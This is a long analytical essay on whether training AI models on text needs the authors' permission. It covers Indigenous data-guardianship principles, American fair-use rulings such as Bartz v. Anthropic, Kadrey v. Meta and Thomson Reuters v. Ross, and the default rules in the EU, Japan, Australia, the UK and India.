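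In 1991 Māori claimants brought a case about traditional knowledge and native plants and animals to the Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. The Tribunal's report, published twenty years later, treated guardianship and property as two different ways of thinking about rights and obligations. It found that Māori did not own taonga (treasured) species, but that their relationship with those species deserved reasonable protection. It also said intellectual property law should favour protecting the cultural integrity of works that express Māori knowledge.

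Guardianship of this kind is easier to defend than perpetual copyright because it allows different duties for different material. A developer might have to remove a leaked secret ceremony, consult guardians before building a product on a collection of songs, and do nothing special about a tale the community itself has published for everyone. But a court or government must be willing to impose these duties. The Tribunal mostly makes recommendations, and according to Ruckstuhl the New Zealand government began to act on these only in 2019.

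Indigenous groups have also written their own rules for data. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), under which a community collectively governs information about itself and keeps the files under its own authority. Loewen-Colón stresses that they did this long before the European Union adopted its data protection regulation. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which are meant to balance the scientific ideal of making data as easy as possible to find and reuse. Neither set binds a developer that has not accepted it, unless a contract or statute makes it binding.

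Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence to give guardianship a legal form. Te Hiku built speech-recognition tools from recordings of Māori speakers. Under the licence, it is the guardian of the data rather than the owner, and others need its permission to use the data, which depends on whether the use benefits Māori. The licence works because Te Hiku holds the recordings and can refuse to share them. It doesn't help with a transcript that an outsider posted years ago.

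Governments have been negotiating over traditional knowledge at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, since 2001. In May 2024 they adopted the responsible committee's first treaty. According to JD Supra's report, the treaty will require patent applicants to disclose when an invention is based on genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, or on traditional knowledge associated with them. A company that patents a drug derived from a healer's remedy would have to say where the knowledge came from.

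The treaty requires disclosure but not consent or payment, and it applies only when somebody seeks a patent. Copying a remedy into a training corpus would not trigger it. If a researcher later asked the trained model for drug candidates and patented one, she might not know that the suggestion came from a community's remedy. The treaty would then let her declare that she does not know the source. It does not cover the winter story, because the story has nothing to do with genetic resources.

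The treaty needs fifteen parties to take effect and does not have them yet. Uganda ratified it in July 2025 and Albania joined in March 2026. When Peru ratified on 8 July 2026, WIPO (2026) said it would announce the starting date once enough countries had joined. The committee that drafted the treaty is still working on traditional knowledge and folklore under a mandate for 2026 and 2027, according to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026).

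## Whether training needs permission: American rulings

When a text is under copyright, as newspaper articles and forum answers are, its owner has the exclusive right to copy it, and American judges decide whether fair use excuses anyone else who did. Three rulings have done most to apply that defence to AI. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on pirated books in the same week of June 2025, and a federal appeals court ruled on summaries of court opinions in September 2026. In the largest case about scraped web pages, newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the judge had not ruled on fair use by early November 2026.

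### The four factors

Under the Copyright Act, a judge considering fair use weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the copier used
- the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

No single factor settles a case, and the copier has to prove the defence.

Most arguments about AI concern purpose and market effect. The Supreme Court set the modern test for purpose in 1994, in a case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A use is transformative if it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and the more transformative it is, the less it matters that the copier made money. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York applied this test to Google, which had scanned millions of library books in full so that people could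 search them. The court excused the copying because the search helped people find books and showed them only short snippets.

The Supreme Court took a stricter view in 2023. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The two pictures looked different, but a magazine could use either to illustrate a story about Prince, so the justices held that the purpose of the use favoured Goldsmith. A copier who adds something new can therefore still lose if the result serves the same purpose as the original.

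Market effect usually means substitution, as when people read a copied article instead of buying the newspaper. Lost licence fees are harder to judge. Any copier could have paid a fee, so if every unpaid fee counted as harm, owners would always win on this factor. Judges therefore count only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and they disagree about whether the market for training data is one of them.

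The other two factors usually matter less. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a news report, because more of the report consists of facts. Copying a whole work counts against the copier unless the purpose requires it, as it did for Google's search tool.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and trained models on parts of that library. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Judge Alsup, who had dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, ruled separately on the training, the scanning and the pirated copies.

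Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He compared the model to a reader who studies books to learn to write, and noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. When the authors argued that Claude would help people produce a flood of competing books, he answered that teaching schoolchildren to write has the same result, and that copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition. He refused to count lost training fees as harm because, in his view, the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market.

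Alsup excused the scanning because Anthropic had bought each printed book and merely replaced it with a digital copy. He did not excuse the pirate library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, and he doubted that any developer could justify pirating books it could have bought. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

He then allowed the authors to represent other owners of books in the pirate library, which made a trial extremely risky for Anthropic. About 482,000 books qualified, so damages would have been roughly $360 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per book and $72 billion at the maximum for deliberate infringement. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave preliminary approval that month, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing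 Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the final approval to July 2026.

Anthropic paid for the way it had obtained the books, not for training, which Alsup had already held to be lawful. Mills nonetheless calls the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training and does not cover claims about what Claude writes. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling, and other judges are free to reject it.

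Under Alsup's reasoning, the source of a copy matters for web text too. A newspaper that posts an article on an open page sends a copy to any browser that requests one, so a developer that scrapes the page looks more like the buyer of a printed book than like a pirate. A crawler may also collect a novel from a pirate site, and the developer could not defend that copy by pointing out that anybody could read the novel there.

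### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed licences with publishers, then given up and downloaded books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision. Like Alsup, he found training highly transformative, but he treated the piracy differently. Because Meta had downloaded the books to train on them, he judged the downloading by that purpose. The authors had no evidence that Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.

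The authors lost on market effect. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests designed to make it do so produced no more than 50 words from any of them. They also said they had lost licence fees for training, but Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. He thought they had a much better argument, which they had barely made, that a model trained on books can help people flood the market with competing books. Meta won because they had offered no evidence that this was happening to their books.

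Chhabria limited his ruling to the thirteen authors who had sued, writing that they had "made the wrong arguments". He also wrote that in many circumstances developers would need to pay for the books they train on. He dismissed the idea that rulings requiring payment would stop the technology, because he thought companies that expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it would find a way to pay authors.

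### Market dilution

Under Chhabria's theory, which lawyers call market dilution, a chatbot can harm romance novelists without repeating their sentences, by helping one person publish hundreds of romances a year that compete for the same readers. Chhabria expected the harm to vary. AI-generated mysteries probably would not reduce Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write because no child can use her education to produce books that fast.

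The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the theory a month earlier, in its May 2025 report. The Office admitted that it was in "uncharted territory", but reasoned that Congress had told judges to consider a use's effect on the market and had not limited that effect to sales lost to copies.

The Office also thought that lost training fees could count as harm, though both judges later held otherwise. It said that where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop, unlicensed training should count against the developer. Where the obstacles to licensing cannot be overcome, there is no market to harm, and this factor may favour the developer. Under that approach, a national newspaper, which can sell a licence, has a much better case than a forum volunteer.

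The Office thought that the fairness of training depended on the circumstances. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the outputs reproduce nothing from the works, but thought that copying from pirate sources to generate competing material was unlikely to be fair when licences were reasonably available. The report does not bind judges, and the Office released it only as a "pre-publication" version. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report's release.

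The main objection to the market dilution theory is that copyright has never protected authors from competition itself. A novelist who loses readers to better novels has no copyright claim. If machine-made romances copy no protected expression, an author who objects to them seems to be claiming the genre, which copyright does not protect. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a video game maker had copied Sega's programs to learn how to make games for Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use, even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's.

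Chhabria's theory does not require a right against competition, however. Anyone may write a romance without permission, but a developer that copied protected books needs a fair use defense, and the judge is deciding whether the consequences of that copying are a reason to reject the defense. Accolade's programmers also still had to write each game, whereas training on books helps give a model the ability to write new books.

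Causation is a more difficult problem. Removing one author's books from a training set would make no noticeable difference to the number of competing romances. The Supreme Court's 1994 decision told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the copier's became widespread, so the author may rely on the effect of training models on everybody's books. But she would still have to show that the protected books made the large number of competing romances possible. A developer could answer that a model trained on out-of-copyright and licensed text would have produced about as many.

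The theory also protects only people who sell their writing. The man who described his addiction on a forum and the volunteer who explains plumbing for free have no sales to lose.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much smaller system than Claude or Llama. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription database lawyers use to find court opinions. The opinions are in the public domain, but Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes, short summaries that Westlaw's editors write of the points of law in each opinion.

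Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted its search engine to let lawyers ask questions in plain English and to answer with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. The program was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing of its own.

After Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, Ross paid the company LegalEase to produce training material, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

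Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. The law firm Klehr's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling* calls the lawsuit the first of its kind against an AI developer. Ross shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the case. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first thought that a jury should decide on fair use, then changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025). He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that the memos' drafters had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

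Bibas rejected the fair-use defence. He found that two of the four fair-use factors, purpose and market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters and that the other two favoured Ross (Ballard Spahr, 2025). He counted harm to a potential market for training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold any. Matthew Sag, a law professor who studies copyright and AI, objected in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that Bibas had barely explained why Ross's copying differed from Google's, when Ross didn't show its users the headnotes either.

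On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, affirmed Bibas's ruling. In her opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and denied that the future of legal AI was at stake. The headnotes were original because editors had to choose which points to cover and how to explain them. Ross's use was not fair because Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose.

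Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training, whereas Westlaw shows them to lawyers. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this might be a slight difference, but she called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) highlights this reasoning because it means that a developer cannot establish a new purpose merely by putting a model between the copied text and the product.

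Montgomery-Reeves distinguished Google's book search, which could lead people to buy the books, from Ross's tool, which aimed to replace Westlaw. She also distinguished earlier software cases, in which programmers had needed to copy code to make programs work together. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," she wrote. Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions but used headnotes because that was quicker.

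She was stricter than Bibas on the amount copied. Ross had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but each headnote is a complete work, and Ross had needed none of them. She conceded only that the nature of the headnotes, which are mostly factual, slightly favoured Ross. She said in a footnote that people at Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials, and that this counted against the company if good faith still mattered in fair use.

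The decision settles less about licence fees than some accounts suggest. The holding that Montgomery-Reeves states at the start of her opinion rests on direct competition for the same purpose, and Brinsa says that Thomson Reuters won on market effect because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Mills, however, reports the decision as a rule that training is never fair use where a market for the data exists or is emerging. Thomson Reuters did argue that such a market existed. Ross replied at the hearing that nobody else had used headnotes for AI, although Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tool on them.

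A later brief from the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, suggests the same. Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in one part that licensing markets exist, but cites the Third Circuit's decision only in a different part, about purpose. The group wants judges to protect those markets, so it would surely have cited the decision in the part about them if the decision had protected them.

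### What the appeal means for chatbots

Lawyers disagree about how far the Third Circuit's decision reaches. Montgomery-Reeves emphasized that Ross's program was not generative, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected other plaintiffs to test her reasoning almost at once. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance titled his article *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

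Madigan has a good argument available, because Ross lost even though its program never showed users any text written by Westlaw's editors. A chatbot can at least sometimes repeat its training text, so its developer is in a worse position on outputs than Ross was. If judges look at the finished product and ignore the training step, the developer must also explain the chatbot's purpose, which resembles a newspaper's when someone asks for a summary of the morning's news.

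But most of what a general chatbot does has no such overlap with any particular text. People use Claude to debug software or draft letters, which newspapers don't do. Ross also had ten million free substitutes for each headnote, and OpenAI did not have that many for the newspaper's article. Developers can train on public-domain and openly licensed text, but there is much less of it, and little of it is recent news. They can therefore come closer than Ross to arguing that the copying was necessary, if they can persuade a judge that the model needs articles of that kind.

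In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work widely read, criticised the decision as "a disservice to fair use". It also thinks the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The objection is serious for headnotes, because an editor has to state a rule of law accurately and briefly, and the judge has often already found the natural wording. If the editor's version is protected, a competitor may have to choose between infringing it and describing the law badly. Montgomery-Reeves limited this danger by not deciding whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words would be protected, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did.

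The merger problem is smaller for most web text. There are many ways to describe a football match or a leaking pipe, so newspapers and forum volunteers would usually pass the originality test easily. The disagreement over purpose matters far more to them.

### The newspapers and the Justice Department

The New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft will test fair use on ordinary web pages. Judge Stein is hearing suits by authors together with suits by the *New York Times* and other publishers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. Both defendants have asked Stein to rule without a trial that training was fair use. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers accuse the companies of wanting a world where they can freely copy entire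 articles.

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Justice Department filed a 20-page statement supporting OpenAI. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) reports that the department considers training highly transformative and wants judges to assess it separately from any infringing output. The department also warned that compulsory licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026). *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports that the filing surprised key federal agencies.

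The department's best argument, which defenders of open use also make, is that perhaps only the largest technology companies could pay for licences. It added that the fees would work as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". In Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), Masnick agrees, although he distrusts the department and finds its argument about competition with China weak. He thinks that denying the big AI companies fair use to punish them would instead protect them from open models made by smaller groups.

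That is a real drawback, but it would depend on what judges required. A ruling that favoured newspapers with licences to sell would not oblige a university to find and pay every blogger. Judges could also treat a non-profit laboratory more leniently than OpenAI, because the purpose factor includes whether the use is commercial.

Ross sent the department's statement to the Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges ruled against Ross later that month. Their ruling is compatible with the department's position, since the department was defending large language models and the Third Circuit was judging a search engine that competed with its source. Such a statement is only an argument, and Stein may reject it.

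News articles are more factual than the novels in Bartz and Kadrey, which favours OpenAI. Publishers also put many articles on open pages, so OpenAI can say that it did not pirate them. But publishers have better evidence of a licensing market. The Copyright Alliance's brief lists deals including OpenAI's 2023 agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer and the *Times*'s 2025 agreement with Amazon. Chatbots may also report the same events to the same readers, so publishers can argue ordinary substitution as well as dilution. Rijo notes that several of the briefs before Stein argue against the dilution theory.

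Owners of unregistered web pages have also sued under the DMCA, which forbids removing author names and copyright notices from works in ways that help infringement, and does not require registration. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI for removing this information from their articles. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because the sites could show no concrete harm, and she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat any particular article of theirs. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, let The Intercept pursue a similar claim. Neither judge decided whether the training itself was fair use.

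### How close fair use comes to open use

All these judges assumed that somebody owned the text. Neither Alsup nor Chhabria suggested that a book becomes free to copy because anyone can find it online, and Montgomery-Reeves upheld the copyright in summaries of public law. None treated text as res nullius, an unowned thing that the first taker may claim, or as common heritage, whose users owe everyone a share.

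In practice, however, a developer that wins on fair use is in nearly the same position as if the text had been open to all. It need not ask, pay or credit the author, who cannot refuse. This is because the Copyright Act describes fair use as "not an infringement", a point the Justice Department's statement stresses. A second developer that trains a similar model in a similar way can plead the same defence.

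Fair use excuses only a particular use, so the text is still owned. Stein could hold that OpenAI trained on an article fairly and still find it liable if ChatGPT reproduced the article. If the article were unowned, anyone could republish it. When training is fair use, the author loses control over that use but keeps most of her other rights, including the rights to sell the text, license a translation and sue an ordinary pirate.

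Another difference is that fair use depends on facts that change. Training that harmed no market in 2020 might harm one in 2028, if publishers have built a market for training data by then. This gives publishers a reason to sign deals even at low prices, because each deal is evidence of a market. A developer that signs one gets text and protection from a lawsuit by that publisher, but the deal also helps other owners argue that the developer should have paid them. OpenAI's agreement with Axel Springer has become evidence against OpenAI in this way.

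The defence also costs money, and losing could mean very large damages. If all 10.8 million of the publishers' works qualified for separate awards, the statutory minimum would come to $8.1 billion. The real figure could be far lower, because American law treats the parts of a compilation as one work when it sets these damages, and the two sides would dispute whether a newspaper's daily edition counts as one work or each article counts separately. Still, a start-up may reasonably avoid text that it probably has a right to use. A rule that text is open would give it a certainty that a case-by-case defence cannot.

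The distinction hardly matters to the forum volunteer. She has almost certainly not registered her answers, so they are already about as open to developers as a work with an expired copyright, whichever way Stein rules. A ruling against fair use would be worth a great deal to a national newspaper, which has registered works, a licensing market and lawyers.

Fair use is also a poor way to share a model's gains. The developer owes nothing unless it loses, and then it owes the people who hold registered copyrights. A judge could award money instead of stopping the training, which would resemble a compulsory licence, but only the owners who had sued would be paid. The Wikipedia volunteers, the public libraries and the community whose story an outsider posted would get nothing either way.

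## Whether training needs permission: rulings and laws elsewhere

An American developer copies text first and may learn from a judge years later whether fair use excused the copying. Governments elsewhere have tried to settle the question in advance by setting a default rule. These rules differ mainly in whether an author can refuse and whether a developer has to pay:

| Default rule | Where | Can the owner refuse? | Does the developer pay? |
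|---|---|---|---|
| Copying allowed unless the owner objects | European Union | Yes, if software can read the objection | Only if the owner objects and then sells a licence |
| Copying broadly allowed | Japan | No, with some exceptions | No |
| Permission required | Australia; the United Kingdom, for commercial training | Yes | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Payment required | India (proposed) | No | Yes, a share of revenue |

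A country's copyright law generally covers only copying done inside that country, so a developer can partly choose which law applies by choosing where to train.

### Allowed unless the owner objects

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy for any purpose unless the owner has expressly objected. For material online, the objection should be machine-readable. Both articles apply only to works that the copier can lawfully access.

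German judges tested these exceptions in a case against LAION, a German non-profit that published a free dataset of links to 5.85 billion images on the web, each with a description. Developers have used the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION's software downloaded each image to check that the description fitted it. One of the images was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued. LAION had copied it from the website of a picture agency whose terms of use forbade automated downloading.

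In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION because it had copied the disputed photograph for scientific research, even though companies could use its free dataset commercially. The judges suggested in passing that an objection in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since software can now interpret ordinary language.

Hamburg's appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, and held that the general exception covered the copying too. It did not accept that software could have read and obeyed the agency's terms in 2021, when LAION made the copy. On this reasoning, wording on a web page that had no legal effect in 2021 could have one today, even if the wording is the same. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

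An objection made through robots.txt can also fail. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that Dutch publishers had not validly objected to scraping by a news-monitoring company, because their files blocked particular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, but not the company's own.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs free news sites that earn money from advertising, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the company's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at a lake. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and the objections of local critics, neither of which appeared in the article.

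Like Company also alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether that required permission. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who independently proposes rulings to the judges, advised them not to answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had used these articles in training. Like Company relied on a right that EU law gives news publishers over the "online use" of their publications, but Szpunar did not regard training as online use.

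In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) gave his opinion on training even though the question was hypothetical, but he warned that some of his views on such points were provisional. He thinks that developers make legally relevant copies when they train a model, but that Article 4 generally permits them. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article funded by Google, had also argued that Article 4 would allow training, but he held that training does not count as copying in the first place because the model records patterns.

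One reasonable objection to applying Article 4 to chatbots is that the directive predates ChatGPT by three years. International copyright law also limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal sale of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar considered these conditions and saw no reason to read Article 4 more narrowly.

According to Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licence revenue. The U.S. Copyright Office would count such a market against a developer. It matters less in Europe, because an owner who wants to sell a licence can object to free copying and then negotiate.

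*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises two limits that Szpunar set on training. Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable objections. Szpunar accepts objections made through robots.txt, including the Google-Extended entry, which sites can use to opt out of training for Google's Gemini. An objection in a site's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

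The bad news for Google in the opinion, reported in Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), concerns the chatbot's answers, not training. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a barrier, or if its answer copies the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably does not infringe under this test, so Like Company could lose its case even if the court accepts its legal argument.

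Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that a publisher consents to these uses by leaving its articles open. That argument had succeeded in the American case *Field v. Google*. Szpunar answered that the same bots may collect pages for both search engines and chatbots, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. Schrepel argues that this contradicts Szpunar's other claim, that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. A publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can turn to another newspaper. The criticism applies more strongly to chatbot answers than to training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse training and stay in search results.

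The judges have begun deliberating and may not follow Szpunar's opinion. If they follow it, they will decide Europe's first generative AI case without ruling on training.

### Who can use the opt-out

Under the European rule, text is its author's property, but developers may copy it unless she objects. This suits a newspaper, which controls its own website and can pay someone to keep its robots.txt file up to date, though the file doesn't cover copies reposted on other sites. A volunteer who answers questions on a forum can't edit the forum's file, so the platform decides whether to object, and it may prefer to sell access to her answers.

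The EU's AI Act addresses a different weakness, that owners can't see whether developers honor their objections. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting objections and to publish a summary of their training data. A national newspaper may learn something from a summary, but a blogger is unlikely to learn whether her pages are in the training data. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training, according to Cornelißen. Site owners would then not have to list each company's crawler.

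### Broadly allowed

Japan comes closest to treating public text as open to all. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let people use a work without permission as long as they don't aim to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. The law lists data analysis as an example. Calculating which words tend to follow others in a novel does not involve enjoying its expression as a reader would, so a company may train a commercial model on the novel without asking or paying.

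Developers also want the qualities of good prose, which is a problem here as it is for the wider argument for open use. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs addressed part of the problem in guidance published in 2024. If a developer trains a model to reproduce the expression of particular works, the training aims at enjoyment, so the exception doesn't apply. Copying only an author's style is allowed.

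The exception also doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The agency's main example is a database that its owner sells for analysis, which a developer may not copy without permission. The same may be true of a website that blocks AI crawlers, if there is reason to think the owner plans to sell its contents as such a database.

An author cannot remove her work from the exception just by stating that she opposes AI training. The prospect of competition from machine-made works in her style, the kind of harm that worried Judge Chhabria, does not remove it either. A Japanese newspaper can regain some control by selling its archive as data. The volunteer has nothing to sell, so developers can use her text without permission unless they set out to reproduce it.

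The guidance doesn't bind judges. Three large newspaper companies, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025, but their suits concern articles its answer engine fetched, not training.

### Permission required

Australia has no general fair use defence. Its law allows "fair dealing" only for listed purposes such as study, criticism and reporting the news, and commercial training isn't on the list. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, raised the possibility of an exception for text and data mining. Writers, musicians and news companies protested, and on 26 October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out.

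Rowland asked an advisory group to consider a scheme for paid collective licences and a cheaper way to bring small copyright claims. The cheaper claims process would help people who can't afford an ordinary lawsuit. Australian authors also don't have to register their work before suing, so the forum volunteer would have a right she could realistically use if she could find out who had copied her answers.

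British law also requires permission for commercial training. Its exception for text and data analysis, in force since 2014, covers only non-commercial research. In 2022 the government planned to widen it to any purpose, with no opt-out, but dropped the plan after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 it proposed a wider exception much like the European Union's.

The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered the online survey, 3 percent supported the government's plan and 88 percent wanted developers to need licences in every case. Because people choose whether to answer a consultation, the figures mostly show how strongly creators felt. Parliament then required the government to report on its options, and in March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred one and left the existing law in place.

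A strict rule may achieve little if developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the London company Stability AI in 2023, alleging that it had trained Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped the training claim before the trial ended because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A company that trains in Virginia or Tokyo needs no permission under British law, and people in Britain can still use its model.

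Defenders of authors could reply that governments can put conditions on selling a model, wherever it was trained. The EU takes this approach in its AI Act and expects companies to respect rights holders' objections under EU law even if they train abroad. Britain could likewise require companies to license the text they train on, but they might then keep their models out of the country. Australia and Britain both give authors the full right of refusal that supporters of the property view claim, but a developer can avoid both laws by training on rented computers abroad.

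### Payment without refusal

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper that proposed giving every developer a licence to train on any copyrighted work it could lawfully access. Owners would receive royalties but could not refuse. The committee rejected an opt-out partly because small creators may not know about it and cannot easily check whether developers obey it. It thought that individual deals would cost too much to negotiate and would favour large companies.

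Developers would owe nothing until they earned money from a model, and would then pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from it. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which developers and copyright owners could challenge in court. Companies already making money from models trained on copyrighted works would also have to pay.

A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and pass it to one organisation for each kind of work, such as music or books, to share among owners. Owners who did not belong to one of these organisations could register their works to claim a share.

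A revenue share is simple to calculate, but if other countries copied it, each would claim a percentage of the same worldwide revenue. If fifty countries each charged 2 percent, a developer would owe all of its revenue.

Keller objects that paying only registered owners also leaves out many of the people whose writing made the models useful. Few forum volunteers would register hundreds of answers to collect a tiny sum. The scheme would pay nothing for a traditional story that copyright doesn't cover.

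Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade association, was on the committee and dissented. It preferred an exception like the European Union's, with an opt-out.

In 1972 the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody can take something without the owner's consent, at a price she accepts, while a liability rule lets others take it without her consent if they pay a price that somebody else sets. India's proposed licence would move authors from a property rule to a liability rule, because they could still claim payment but could no longer refuse.

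The Indian scheme may be better than the European rule for a writer who only wanted to be paid, since most authors who don't object under the European rule get nothing. It is worse for the man who described his addiction on a forum, because he wanted control over his story, not a royalty. Like the heritage view, the scheme stops individuals from withholding text that many people can use, but the proceeds go to owners rather than to everyone.

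Some Europeans also want developers to pay. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, urged the European Commission to find the best way to pay authors, possibly through a remuneration right. Such a right entitles an author to payment for a use she can't forbid. In many European countries, authors already receive similar payments for private copying, funded by charges on blank discs, phones and other devices.

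According to Schrepel, Szpunar also thinks a fixed tariff may work better than separate negotiations where deals are expensive to make. The European Parliament was less willing to give up copyright holders' right to refuse. In a non-binding resolution in March 2026, it called for fair payment but rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee.

### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

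All these rules concern the copies that a developer makes while collecting text and training. If the finished model also contains copies, anyone who copies or distributes the model may need permission too, wherever the training took place. In November 2025, judges in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions within a week about whether a model contains copies.

After Getty dropped its training claim, it argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into Britain by offering Stable Diffusion for download there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court rejected this claim on 4 November. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's pictures.

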